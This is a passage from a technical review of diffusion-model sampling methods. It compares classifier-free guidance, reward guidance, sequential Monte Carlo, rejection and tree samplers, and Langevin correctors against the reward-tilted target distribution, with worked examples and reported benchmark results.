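| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

The two samplers agree without guidance, but with it they differ from each other and from the target, and the gap widens as γ grows. At γ = 7.5 the deterministic sampler has less than a twentieth of the target's variance. (The paper's text mistakenly puts the stochastic sampler's variance at high guidance at about twice the target's, but its own formulas make it about half.) All these figures assume exact scores and infinitely small steps, so guidance is not asymptotically exact, and more computation can't close the gap.

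Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, with guidance at strength γ, each step of the stochastic sampler amounts to two moves. One denoises towards the ordinary distribution for the prompt. The other is a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher density, here that of the noisy product at strength 2γ − 1. A single step gives the walk too little time to settle, so at γ = 2 the sampler ends at variance 0.583, between the 1 that denoising alone would give and the 0.5 that the walk would reach if it settled.

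In a second example, the prompt selects one of two well-separated clusters, centred at −3 and 3. Every point in the selected cluster already fits the prompt, so the reward is the same for all of them and the tilt at any γ above 1 is almost exactly the original cluster. Both guided samplers still produce samples with a shifted mean, and the deterministic sampler's output is also lopsided. This happens because the two clusters overlap at high noise, where guidance pushes samples away from the other cluster.

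### What the guided flow produces instead

An exact formula now exists for the deterministic sampler's output. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, show that the density of the finished images is proportional to

p(x_0 | c)^γ p(x_0)^(1−γ) × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g_s² ‖∇ log p_s(x_s | c) − ∇ log p_s(x_s)‖² ds).

The first part is the tilt. The integral runs along the guided sampler's path to x_0, and g_s² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. Images lose probability if their path crosses regions where the prompt greatly changes the score. The factor containing the integral has no effect when γ is 0 or 1, or when the two scores differ by the same amount everywhere, as they do for two Gaussians that differ only in their means.

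The formula reproduces the table. In the one-dimensional example at γ = 3, the tilt's density is proportional to exp(−x_0²), and the integral gives a second factor of exp(−x_0²). Their product, exp(−2x_0²), has variance 0.25.

Applying the formula to a real generator would require tracing whole paths, so Jiang and Ma use it to design a guidance schedule instead. In the common noising process, the rate g_s² varies by about two orders of magnitude, so a constant γ gives the noisiest steps most of the influence. Their schedule evens out this influence and weakens guidance at very high and very low noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, they report less colour saturation at high guidance and a better balance of diversity and fidelity. The schedule changes the weighting inside the integral but doesn't remove the integral, so the output still doesn't follow the tilted distribution.

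Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, make the result more explicit by assuming more about the distributions. They treat the images for a prompt as a mixture of Gaussian clusters with centres μ_k, weights π_k and a shared covariance Σ. The clusters lie at equal distances from a common centre m. The distribution without a prompt is a single Gaussian N(m, Σ), a deliberately coarse stand-in, since real generators produce much worse images without a prompt. The deterministic guided sampler then has the density

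W_γ(x_0) Σ_k π_k N(x_0; m + γ(μ_k − m), γΣ),

W_γ(x_0) = γ^(n/2) exp(−((γ − 1)/(2γ)) ‖z(x_0)‖²).

Here n is the number of dimensions, z(x_0) is the initial noise that the guided sampler turns into x_0, and Σ sets the scale for the length of z(x_0). The mixture's clusters are γ times as far from the centre and have γ times the variance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster. The guided flow would produce this stretched mixture exactly if its starting noise also had γ times the usual variance. Real samplers start from ordinary noise, so they draw distant starting points too rarely, and W_γ accounts for this. W_γ is largest for the image generated from zero noise, and the output concentrates around that image.

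However large γ is, the concentration coefficient (γ − 1)/(2γ) never exceeds one half, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that W_γ never becomes narrower than a Gaussian with covariance Σ. If the prompt adds nothing, so that every μ_k equals m, the stretch and the concentration cancel and leave N(m, Σ) unchanged.

Guidance also misses the tilt when the prompted distribution has two equally weighted clusters at −3 and 3 with unit variance and the unprompted distribution is N(0, 1). At γ = 3 the tilt itself moves the clusters to −9 and 9, still with unit variance, so even an exact sampler would show this exaggeration. The guided sampler's upper cluster has its median near 8.1, drawn inwards towards the zero-noise image at 0, and the middle half of its samples covers a range about a third wider than in the tilt. Guidance came out too narrow in Bradley and Nakkiran's example, while here each cluster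 is too wide, so the sign of the error depends on the distributions.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their theory on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, and models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They grouped the generated images into clusters and found that stronger guidance moved each cluster along the direction given by their theory, with no net movement along random directions. This is weak support, because they determined each cluster's direction from where the cluster ended up at γ = 12.

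In a stricter test, they chose prompts whose images split almost evenly into two kinds at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, and checked which kind the zero-noise image was. An input of all zeros often gave broken images, so they removed only the coarse part of the noise. On FLUX-Klein-9B, with 512 starting noises per prompt, the share of images of the zero-noise image's kind grew with γ, though some of the other kind remained even at high guidance. The result supports their account of where the images go, but it doesn't measure how far the guided distribution is from the tilt. The tilt can also favour one kind if the prompt raises that kind's probability more.

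### Guidance with a learned reward

Reward guidance replaces the classifier with a reward model. A stochastic step of the base sampler has a mean μ_t(x_t) and adds fresh noise of some size τ_t. The tilt requires moving the mean by τ_t² ∇V_t. Plug-in guidance substitutes the plug-in estimate for the soft value:

x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t) + η_t ∇r(E[x_0 | x_t]) + τ_t ε.

The derivation fixes η_t at λτ_t². As Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *NoiseTilt*, people in practice tune η_t as a free parameter, so the result doesn't correspond to any particular λ. This problem adds to the plug-in's gradient error, which the previous section worked out.

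Hwang and colleagues have a different complaint about plug-in guidance. The network learned to denoise images whose imperfections look like random noise, and a reward gradient has visible structure, so adding it drives the sampler into states that the network handles badly. NoiseTilt first whitens the gradient. It sorts the gradient's values within small blocks, clips them to the range that real Gaussian noise would almost always occupy, and repeats this in several transformed versions of the image. The whitened gradient w_t then replaces part of the fresh noise:

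x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t) + τ_t (√ρ w_t + √(1 − ρ) ε),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

Because x_t fully determines w_t, the step's mean shifts by τ_t √ρ w_t and the variance of its random part falls to 1 − ρ times the original, although Hwang and colleagues describe this as leaving the mean unchanged. Whitening also gives w_t roughly the length of ordinary noise, so the shift hardly depends on how steep the reward is, whereas the tilt's shift is proportional to the gradient of the soft value. NoiseTilt therefore approximates the direction of the tilted step but not its size. Taking more steps doesn't correct the size, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the step length. If ρ stays fixed and the gradient keeps its direction, the total shift grows as the steps get finer.

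NoiseTilt works well for raising rewards. In a test on FLUX with 25 sampling steps, the target was the Aesthetic Score, a learned measure of visual appeal. Unguided images scored 6.03, the best of 20 unguided images scored 6.73, and the best of 20 with plug-in guidance scored 6.76. A single NoiseTilt run scored 7.45, and the best of 20 scored 7.97. This comparison counts network evaluations but not the backward pass needed for each gradient. ImageReward, which NoiseTilt was not optimising, rose from 1.05 without guidance to 1.26 for the single run, but was 1.17 for the best of 20. With PickScore as the target, a single run beat every baseline on PickScore, but its ImageReward was 0.53, against 0.69 for the best of 20 unguided images. None of these scores measures diversity.

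Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, avoid the backward pass. Their method denoises N images side by side. At a few intermediate steps it predicts the clean image for each, scores the predictions, and adds to the score of every image a multiple of

(x̂_best − x̂_i) / σ_t²,

where x̂_i is the prediction for image i and x̂_best is the highest-scoring prediction. This copies the form of the exact correction, with x̂_best in place of the reweighted average.

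Kim and colleagues prove that their term is the limit, as λ goes to infinity, of an estimate of that correction built from the N predictions. In that limit, all the weight goes to the single best prediction, whether or not it is a likely ending for the image receiving the push. The predictions are also blurry averages, while a valid estimate needs sampled images. The method limits the damage by acting on only two to four steps of a run. Kim and colleagues liken a longer window of steps to a larger λ, but no choice of window makes the output match the tilt at a finite λ. Their variant with soft weights keeps λ finite but still relies on the blurry predictions.

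On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method raised the average ImageReward of four images from −0.001 to 0.506 and increased the time to generate them from 7.1 to 8.1 seconds. The gain for the best image of four was much smaller on the stronger Stable Diffusion XL, from 1.228 to 1.259 with a 100-step stochastic sampler. In a test of timing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, guiding from step 20 of 100 did little because the predictions were still too vague to rank. Guiding from step 80 raised ImageReward but no longer improved GenEval, because the layout was already settled.

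Kim and colleagues also measured diversity as the distance between images in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. At equal reward, their images were more varied than those from a sampler that copies and drops particles, but this is a weak comparison because copying itself reduces variety. Their method still pulls every image in a batch towards the same prediction, and the comparison doesn't show how varied samples from the tilt would be at that reward.

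CFG causes a further problem for these methods. Kim and colleagues run Stable Diffusion with CFG at 7.5, so the base distribution is whatever the guided sampler produces. But the combined score that the sampler follows is not the score of noisy versions of those images. The rule that the tilted score equals the base score plus ∇V_t therefore doesn't hold, and even a perfect soft value would not make the sampler draw from the tilt of that base distribution.

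### If users want fidelity

People who turn up the guidance want clear pictures that follow the prompt, and they may not care which distribution the pictures come from. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that perceived quality does not measure how close the pictures are to the true distribution for the prompt, and they see two ways guidance could raise perceived quality. The guided distribution might be more pleasing even with perfect scores, or guidance might keep the sampler away from regions where the network's learned score is inaccurate.

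They illustrate the second possibility with a small network trained on a one-dimensional distribution that has one dominant cluster. The network learned the score well near that cluster and badly elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed visibly from those drawn with the exact score. At γ = 3, both sets of samples concentrated near the cluster and differed less. If large generators behave in the same way, a faithful sampler of the tilt would reproduce network errors that guidance hides. The example only partly supports the reply, because guidance improves the samples by leaving out the rest of the distribution.

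Standard measures also support guidance only at moderate strength. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares generated and real images as whole collections, is best at small guidance strengths. The Inception Score, which depends more on the quality of individual images, keeps rising beyond that point. At large strengths, colours saturate and fidelity drops.

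In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compare guidance with the tilt on a two-dimensional mixture whose tilt they can compute. They measure fidelity to the prompt by the average of log p(c | x_0), and coverage by the KL divergence from the distribution without a prompt. At the same fidelity, the tilt stays closer to that distribution than guidance does, because the tilt minimises this divergence for a given average reward. At γ = 5 the guided samples formed tight clouds, some of them in regions where the original data almost never fall.

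By this definition, then, guidance gains no fidelity by missing the tilt. Users may mean something else by fidelity, and testing that directly would require showing them guided images beside samples from the exact tilt, which nobody can yet produce for a large generator. The closest substitute is Chen and colleagues' learned schedule, which varies γ over the run to bring the guided output as near to the tilt as a change of schedule allows. They report that it balances prompt consistency and coverage as well as or better than constant guidance on ImageNet and on captioned photographs.

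## When do particle samplers reach the tilt?

Guidance alters each denoising step, and its errors remain in the finished images. A particle sampler can start from the same imperfect guidance, or from none, and correct the errors by weighting. It denoises K candidate images, called particles, in parallel, and at intermediate noise levels it copies the promising ones and drops others. This technique, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), comes from statistics. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) used it to build a general sampler for diffusion models in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*.

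### Propose, weight, resample

The sampler draws K noise images x_T and gives each the weight exp(V̂_T(x_T)), where V̂_t is an estimate of the soft value, usually the plug-in. It then repeats three operations until the images are clean.

1. Resample: draw K particles with replacement from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A heavy particle may appear several times and a light one not at all. Afterwards all weights are equal.
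2. Propose: move each particle one denoising step by drawing x_{t−1} from a proposal q(x_{t−1} | x_t), which can be the base model's own step or a guided one.
3. Weight: give each particle the weight

w = [p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V̂_t(x_t)).

The first factor corrects for a guided proposal and equals 1 when q is the base step. The second is the ratio of successive value estimates. Copies of a particle diverge only if the sampler adds fresh noise, so with a deterministic sampler they stay identical.

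Multiplying the second factors along one path, together with the initial weight, gives

exp(V̂_T(x_T)) × exp(V̂_{T−1}(x_{T−1}) − V̂_T(x_T)) × … × exp(V̂_0(x_0) − V̂_1(x_1)) = exp(V̂_0(x_0)).

The intermediate estimates cancel in the total weight of a path, and the final value V̂_0 is known exactly because it is λ r(x_0), the scaled reward of the finished image. The total weight is therefore the one the tilt requires, however inaccurate the intermediate estimates are. The initial weight also tilts the starting noise, as step-by-step reweighting requires.

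Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as K grows, under regularity conditions on the proposals and weights but with no condition on the accuracy of the value estimates. The cancellation shows that the guarantee doesn't require exact estimates, although Jain and colleagues state that it does. The guarantee does require the division by the old value, because a weight of exp(V̂_{t−1}) alone would count the same expected reward again at every stage.

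Two noisy images from the three-kind example illustrate the correction. One is certain to become B, and the other is equally likely to become A or C. At λ = 1 their soft values are 1 and 1.43, so the sampler should favour the second by a factor of 1.54. Suppose the estimator gives both a value of 1, their average reward. The sampler then keeps them in equal numbers. The final weights are exp(r − 1), which is 1 for B, 0.37 for A and 2.72 for C. Final images that come from the second noisy image therefore have an average weight of 1.54, which corrects the estimator's error.

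With a worse estimator, the same correction needs too many particles to be practical. Suppose the estimates for the two states are 5 and 0, and each state has two of the four particles. Resampling then eliminates the second state in 97 per cent of runs. In the other 3 per cent, a surviving particle from that state ends with about 230 times the weight of a B image on average. These rare survivors would restore the right proportions if there were enough particles, but with four the user nearly always gets only B images.

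### How many images the weights are worth

The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of particles, K, when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one particle holds nearly all the weight. For example, four candidates with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2 have weights 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4 at λ = 1, so the best candidate holds 61 per cent of the total and the ESS is about 2.3. At λ = 3 the weights are 1, 1, 20 and 403, the best candidate holds 95 per cent, and the ESS is about 1.1. Four new particles drawn in proportion to the weights are all copies of the best candidate 14 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 81 per cent of the time at λ = 3.

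A high ESS does not show that the sampler has reached the target, because ESS is computed only from the images in the batch. In the three-kind example, four draws from the base are all A with probability 0.13. When that happens, their weights are equal and the ESS is at its maximum of 4, although A has a probability of only 1.3 per cent under the target at λ = 3.

The simplest particle method is importance sampling, which weights only the finished images. Wu and colleagues note that the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the base to the target. At 20 nats, that is roughly e^20, or about 500 million images. SMC needs fewer because it spreads the reweighting over the run, so the particles that survive one stage can diversify before the next. Better estimates of the soft value and better proposals make the weights more even. If the soft value is exact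 and the proposals and starting noise are drawn from the tilted process, all the weights are equal and a single particle is an exact sample.

### Shared ancestors

Resampling also duplicates particles. Two particles drawn in the same resampling are copies of one parent with probability 1/ESS, which is 44 per cent for the four candidates at λ = 1 and 90 per cent at λ = 3. Shared ancestry builds up over repeated resampling. Even with equal weights, two final images from a run with four particles and five resampling stages share an ancestor with probability 1 − (3/4)^5, or 76 per cent, and unequal weights generally make this more likely. Over a long run, every particle can descend from one early noisy image, a failure known as lineage collapse.

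Copies of the same ancestor look more alike the later they are made. Early copies still receive most of the fresh noise and can become different pictures, while copies made at step 80 of 100 share a settled layout and differ in detail. Early resampling therefore preserves more variety, but it relies on value estimates at the noise levels where the plug-in is least informative. Many samplers compromise by resampling only when the ESS falls below a threshold and carrying the weights forward otherwise.

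This is consistent with the convergence proof, which concerns the distribution of a growing population. A single batch of four or sixteen particles can consist of near-copies. To get several independent images, a user has to run the sampler several times and take one particle from each run, chosen at random in proportion to the final weights. Each image then requires K denoising runs, and a small K still biases the result. If the sampler reweights four finished images in the three-kind example at λ = 3, one draw per run gives C 33 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent in the target. With 64 images per run, it gives C about 84 per cent of the time.

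Published samples sometimes come from a single run and sometimes from several. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the displayed samples of the digit 7 are all particles from one run of 64. Their ImageNet pictures come from four separate runs of 16 particles. Only samples from separate runs can show how much independent draws vary.

### Four samplers that keep the target

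Wu and colleagues' Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS) uses plug-in guidance as its proposal and corrects it with the weights above. With one particle, it reduces to plug-in guidance. They tested it on a two-dimensional Gaussian with an exact score and three kinds of condition, such as fixing one coordinate. The squared error in TDS's estimate of the mean fell in proportion to 1/K, while the error of plain guidance stayed the same however many samples it drew. TDS requires guidance's backward pass for every particle at every step.

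Feynman–Kac (FK) steering proposes from the base model, so it needs no reward gradient. Jain and colleagues reimplemented it with two kinds of weight. The "difference" weight uses the change in the predicted image's reward and cancels as above. The "max" weight is the exponential of λ times the highest predicted reward so far in the particle's lineage, and it does not cancel. If the predicted reward stayed at r through five stages, the weights would multiply to exp(5λr), which is the tilt at five times the intended λ, unless a final weight divided out the excess.

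DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) keeps the guided proposal of TDS but multiplies the value estimates, in both the guidance and the weights, by a factor γ_t that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the clean image. This tempering limits the influence of the estimates at high noise, where they are least accurate. Since γ_t ends at 1, the product along a path is still exp(λ r(x_0)), so the target does not change.

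In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that learns a better proposal while sampling. It runs a batch of particles, computes the weight of each path, and raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. The power keeps the reweighted paths within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler, so that a few extreme weights cannot dominate the training. A small network then learns to shift the noise added at each step so that the reweighted paths become more probable. The sampler runs again with this shift, and new weights correct the remaining mismatch. They prove that moving the proposal towards the target in these tempered steps steadily reduces the variance of the weights, although error from fitting the network can undo part of the gain. For any fixed network the weights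 preserve the target, so the method is as exact as TDS as K grows.

When the generator runs with classifier-free guidance, the base that all four samplers tilt is whatever the guided steps produce.

### Choosing within a single line

*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVDD (Soft Value-based Decoding in Diffusion models), which looks similar but follows one image instead of a population. At each step, SVDD draws M candidates from the base model's denoising distribution, picks one with probability proportional to exp(V̂_{t−1}), and continues from it. Separate runs share no ancestors, so their images are independent.

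SVDD gains this independence by giving up the correction. It compares only candidates with the same parent, so it discards the information that one parent's candidates were better on the whole than another's. In the earlier example, the two noisy images have estimates of 1 each. If the base reaches them equally often, SVDD picks either with equal probability, then reweights the endings. It produces A 6 per cent of the time, B 50 and C 44, whereas the tilt gives 7, 39 and 53. More candidates don't help here, because the method reaches the tilt only if M grows and the value estimates are exact.

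Li and colleagues recommend running SVDD by default with the temperature 1/λ set to zero, so that it always takes the candidate with the highest estimated value, and drawing 5 to 20 candidates per step. SVDD then searches for high reward instead of sampling from the tilt, and the number of candidates, not λ, determines how far it departs from the base.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison of M candidates with rejection sampling. The sampler proposes one next state from the base, accepts it with probability exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − b), where b is an upper bound on the size of λr, and proposes again if it rejects. Accepted states follow the base step reweighted by V̂ exactly, without needing M to go to infinity. But the expected number of proposals can reach e^{2b} per step. For b = 3 and 50 steps,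 the worst case is about 20,000 expected proposals for one image.

They replace b with a learned baseline B_t(x_t), a network's prediction of a level that the values of proposals from x_t rarely exceed. The sampler accepts any proposal above this baseline outright. At a state with poor prospects, it then no longer has to wait for a proposal as good as the best from any state. Proposals above the baseline get less probability than they should, and a parameter δ caps how often this happens. A smaller δ reduces the error but requires more proposals.

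Madhow and colleagues bound the resulting error without requiring infinite resources, which SMC theory does not usually do at small K. Their bound has two parts, and δ controls only one. The other is the error of the value estimates, multiplied by a factor of up to e^{2b}/2 (about 200 at b = 3), and later weights do not remove it. In a two-dimensional mixture, their sampler matched the alignment strength of best-of-n with a seventh of the queries to the base model, and that of plain rejection sampling with about a twelfth. On a diffusion language model, it used 20 to 40 per cent fewer queries than best-of-n. These tests do not show how the method performs on images, where the value estimates are harder to learn.

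### Trees

Jain and colleagues' Diffusion Tree Sampling corrects its value estimates with the rewards of earlier rollouts. Each iteration starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing among a noisy image's existing children with probability proportional to exp(V̂). When it reaches a node with room for another child, it draws one from the base step and starts a new rollout there. A node may have up to 2N^0.8 children after N visits (about 80 after 100), so the tree grows widest where the reward is high. In a two-dimensional test against values computed from 1,000 rollouts, the tree's estimates had lower bias and variance than either the plug-in estimate or the estimate from a single completed run.

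The convergence proof assumes that a node's value is the log of the average over its children. The paper's pseudocode uses the sum instead, so the proof doesn't cover it. Summing would favour branches merely because the sampler had explored them more. Once the tree is built, drawing more images from it requires no network evaluations, but the images can only come from existing leaves, so a large batch will contain repeats.

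The greedy variant, Diffusion Tree Search, always follows the child with the highest sum of its value and a bonus that favors rarely visited children. It searches for one good image and does not sample the tilt. The table lists the limits of all these methods when the value estimates are imperfect.

| Method | What grows | Limit | What loses exactness in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | particles | the tilt | small K |
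| FK steering, difference weights | particles | the tilt | returning the best particle |
| DAS | particles | the tilt | small K |
| Trust-region SMC | particles | the tilt | returning the best particle |
| SVDD at finite λ | candidates per step | steps reweighted by the estimate | the greedy default |
| Rejection with learned baselines | proposals, as δ shrinks | steps reweighted by the estimate | value errors |
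| Diffusion Tree Sampling | rollouts | the tilt | the greedy search variant |

Returning the highest-reward particle removes the guarantee of sampling from the tilt, even if every earlier step was exact. As K grows, that particle's reward approaches the highest reward the base can produce, regardless of λ. Without resampling, this procedure is best-of-n over the initial noise.

### Tests on images

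Jain and colleagues came closest to testing the tilt on real images. They took generators trained without labels and used a classifier's log probability of a class as the reward, with λ = 1, so the target was the distribution of images of that class. Each method had a million denoiser evaluations, and they scored 5,000 images per class. The table gives averages over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. FID is the Fréchet Inception distance to real images, and diversity is the average CLIP distance between generated images.

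| Sampler | FID (lower is better) | Mean reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in guidance | 0.486 | −0.002 | 0.551 |
| TDS | 0.487 | −0.046 | 0.469 |
| FK steering, difference weights | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
| DAS | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

The three samplers with the highest rewards are also the furthest from the real images. TDS and FK steering have the lowest diversity, which fits lineage collapse, and Jain and colleagues saw this collapse directly in images of cars. Plug-in guidance has the highest diversity, but partly because it often produces images that the base model cannot, so diversity alone is a poor measure of closeness to the target. TDS matches plain guidance on FID despite its guarantee, because the guarantee is for infinitely many particles and doesn't cover a fixed budget.

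The tree method's lead over DAS is about as large as the variation between classes. FID is also an indirect measure here. Even exact samples from the tilt would not score zero, because the classifier is only about 85 per cent accurate and the generator is imperfect.

A test on MNIST separates the sampler's errors from flaws in the target distribution. The reward was the highest log probability that a classifier gave to any even digit. All clear even digits score about the same, so the tilted distribution should keep them in the base model's proportions. TDS produced too many 2s and too few 4s, an imbalance that came from the sampler. Diffusion Tree Sampling had the lowest FID, at 0.007, compared with 0.027 for FK steering, 0.031 for DAS and 0.053 for TDS. DAS had slightly higher diversity than Diffusion Tree Sampling, at 0.603 compared with 0.597.

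Wu and colleagues' MNIST test is less informative about exactness. The share of images that the classifier assigned to the right digit rose with the number of particles, K, and was nearly perfect at K = 64, well above the share for guidance. But the same classifier defined the target, and a sampler that returned 64 copies of one good image of a 7 would also score perfectly.

Text-to-image experiments mostly measure how well a sampler finds high-reward images. Wang and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL towards ImageReward at λ = 20 and reported the score of the best image from each run. On version 1.5, unsteered images averaged 0.233. The best of four independent images averaged 0.750, and the best of four particles under FK steering averaged 0.718. With eight images or particles, the averages were 0.945 and 0.930. Trust-region SMC reached 0.979 with two runs of four particles.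 This is also eight denoising runs, but the count excludes the 200 training updates of its network.

FK steering thus scored lower than independent draws on the reward it was steering towards. Copying is a plausible reason, since eight particles with shared ancestors offer fewer distinct candidates to choose from. Heavy copying is likely because λ is so large. The gap between the average image and the best of four suggests that rewards for one prompt vary by about half a point, and at λ = 20 a half-point difference multiplies the weight by e^10, about 22,000. With weights this uneven, the ESS of four particles can hardly stay above 1.

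On the stronger XL model, FK steering with eight particles beat the best of eight independent images, 1.238 to 1.195, and trust-region SMC reached 1.275. The order reversed on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear. The best of eight scored 0.811, FK steering 0.723 and trust-region SMC 0.660, against 0.551 without steering. The drop from 0.811 to 0.660 is large, though Wang and colleagues call the secondary scores comparable.

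The trust-region SMC paper reports no diversity score for images. On text, its method had the lowest diversity of those tested. The share of distinct single words was 0.594 for the unsteered language model, 0.520 for FK steering with 48 particles and 0.488 for trust-region SMC. The paper names diversity as the method's main limitation.

Jain and colleagues' text-to-image tests also recorded the highest reward found for each prompt. Diffusion Tree Search matched best-of-n on ImageReward with up to five times less compute. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward and animal names as prompts, FK steering found the highest scores at every budget, but its images were visibly over-optimised. The tree search kept closer to the prompts. FK steering ran with max weights at λ = 10, a setting whose weights do not cancel, and the reported result was the top score. The distorted animals are therefore evidence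 about this kind of search and don't show that SMC aimed at the tilt would produce them.

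## Can Markov chain moves or path weights make guidance exact?

The particle samplers of the previous section need an estimate of the soft value for every noisy image. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) needs no such estimate, because it supplies a density at every noise level whose score the sampler already has:

G_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t | c)^γ p_t(x_t)^(1−γ).

At t = 0, G_t is the tilted distribution that guidance aims for. At pure noise, both factors are the same Gaussian, so G_T is ordinary noise. The densities G_t therefore lead from a distribution that is easy to sample to the target. Guidance misses the target because its images stop following G_t along the way. A sampler can apply Markov chain moves at each noise level until the images follow G_t, or it can let them deviate and correct for this with path weights.

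### Langevin steps between denoising steps

Langevin dynamics moves an image at a fixed noise level by repeating the step

x ← x + (η/2) ∇log G_t(x) + √η ε,

where η is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The drift pulls x towards higher density and the noise spreads it out. For very small η the two balance when x follows G_t, so images that follow G_t go on following it. Images that start anywhere else approach G_t as the steps accumulate. Only the score of G_t enters the step, so nobody has to know its normalising constant.

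A predictor-corrector scheme alternates between a predictor, which takes one denoising step to the next noise level, and a corrector, which runs K Langevin steps there. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of scheme annealed MCMC. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) means sampling by a random walk that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

A denoising step is valid only between noised versions of the same distribution, which the densities G_t are not. This doesn't matter here, because the distribution of a Langevin chain that has run long enough doesn't depend on where it started. Whatever errors the predictor makes, the images follow G_t once the chain has mixed, and at t = 0 they follow the tilt. The earlier levels only have to give the last chain a good start, because a chain started from noise at t = 0 would take impractically long to reach the likely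 images.

In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the tilt has variance 0.667 at γ = 2, and the sampler's final variance approaches this value as K, the number of Langevin steps per noise level, increases. Here the predictor is a deterministic denoising step for the prompt, and each Langevin step adds as much noise as an ordinary stochastic sampling step. With infinitely fine noise levels, the final variance is 0.750 for one Langevin step per level, 0.708 for two, 0.687 for four and 0.674 for ten. The error roughly halves each time K doubles. Using more noise levels with the same K doesn't help, because each Langevin step becomes proportionally shorter.

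The same argument applies to a learned reward. The plug-in λ r(E[x_0 | x_t]) is a poor estimate of the soft value at high noise, but the density p_t(x_t) exp(λ r(E[x_0 | x_t])) still becomes the reward-tilted target at t = 0. A corrector that mixes at each noise level would therefore reach the target without a better estimate, though each step requires a backward pass through the plug-in estimate.

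### The corrector inside guidance

The Langevin step that Bradley and Nakkiran found inside stochastic CFG comes from splitting the sampler's drift. Write s_c for the score with the prompt, s_u for the score without it and g_t² for the rate at which the noising process adds noise. The stochastic sampler's drift uses the guided score at full rate, and this splits into two halves:

g_t² [γ s_c + (1 − γ) s_u] = ½ g_t² s_c + ½ g_t² [(2γ − 1) s_c + (2 − 2γ) s_u].

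The first half is the drift of the deterministic sampler for the prompt. The second half, together with the fresh noise, is a Langevin step on the noisy product at strength 2γ − 1, which is 14 when γ = 7.5. Adding more of these corrector steps would carry the images past the intended target, so a sampler meant to produce the tilt at 7.5 must run its extra steps at 7.5.

The equivalence was tested on Stable Diffusion XL by comparing 200 steps of CFG with 100 denoising steps that each included one Langevin step. The images looked about equally strongly guided. In further runs with 1,000 denoising steps, adding more Langevin steps improved image quality and also made the guidance look stronger. Further steps would not change the distribution of a chain that had already mixed, so the stronger guidance means that one Langevin step per noise level was too few for the chain to mix.

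Surprisingly, enough Langevin steps sometimes gave good images even at γ = 1, without guidance. The path is already correct at γ = 1, so with exact scores and fine steps a corrector would leave the distribution unchanged. The gain must come from correcting errors caused by the network or the step size. Du and colleagues report a larger effect of the same kind on ImageNet, where they guided an unconditional generator with a classifier at strength 1. An independent classifier assigned the requested class to 18.6 per cent of images from the ordinary sampler and 65.8 per cent after Langevin correction, while FID stayed at 30.5. Better images after correction are therefore weak evidence that the corrector fixed the path.

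### Several prompts at once

Correctors also apply to targets that combine several distributions. A product of the distributions for several prompts keeps the images that are likely under all of them. Du and colleagues use the form

p(x_0) × Π_i [p(x_0 | c_i) / p(x_0)],

which is the unprompted distribution tilted at λ = 1 by the sum of the rewards log p(x_0 | c_i) − log p(x_0). A power p(x_0)^β is the tilt of p by its own log density with λ = β − 1. Dividing by a power of another prompt's distribution steers images away from that prompt.

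Adding the scores of the noisy distributions gives the score of their product at each noise level. As with guidance, this product differs from the distribution obtained by multiplying the original distributions and then adding noise. The starting distribution also changes. For a plain product of two distributions it is G_T = N(0, I/2), so the usual starting noise, N(0, I), is too wide.

In a two-dimensional test, Du and colleagues multiplied a ring of eight Gaussians by a thin vertical strip and measured the samples' average log-likelihood under the true product. The ordinary sampler with summed scores reached −6.47. Giving it as many steps as the corrected samplers raised this only to −2.92, while Langevin correction repaired the error in the path and reached 1.79.

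Their image test is harder to interpret. They trained a generator on 64 × 64 pictures of cubes, giving it the position of one cube per picture, and then multiplied together up to five copies of it to fix up to five positions. The table gives the share of images with every cube in place. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a relative of Langevin dynamics that gives the image momentum, so it travels in one direction for several gradient steps. The next subsection explains the accept step and the energy network.

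| Network and sampler | One position | Five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Score network, ordinary sampler | 70.8 | 57.4 |
| Score network, Langevin | 75.0 | 60.2 |
| Score network, HMC without accept step | 79.1 | 62.3 |
| Energy network, ordinary sampler | 71.0 | 51.0 |
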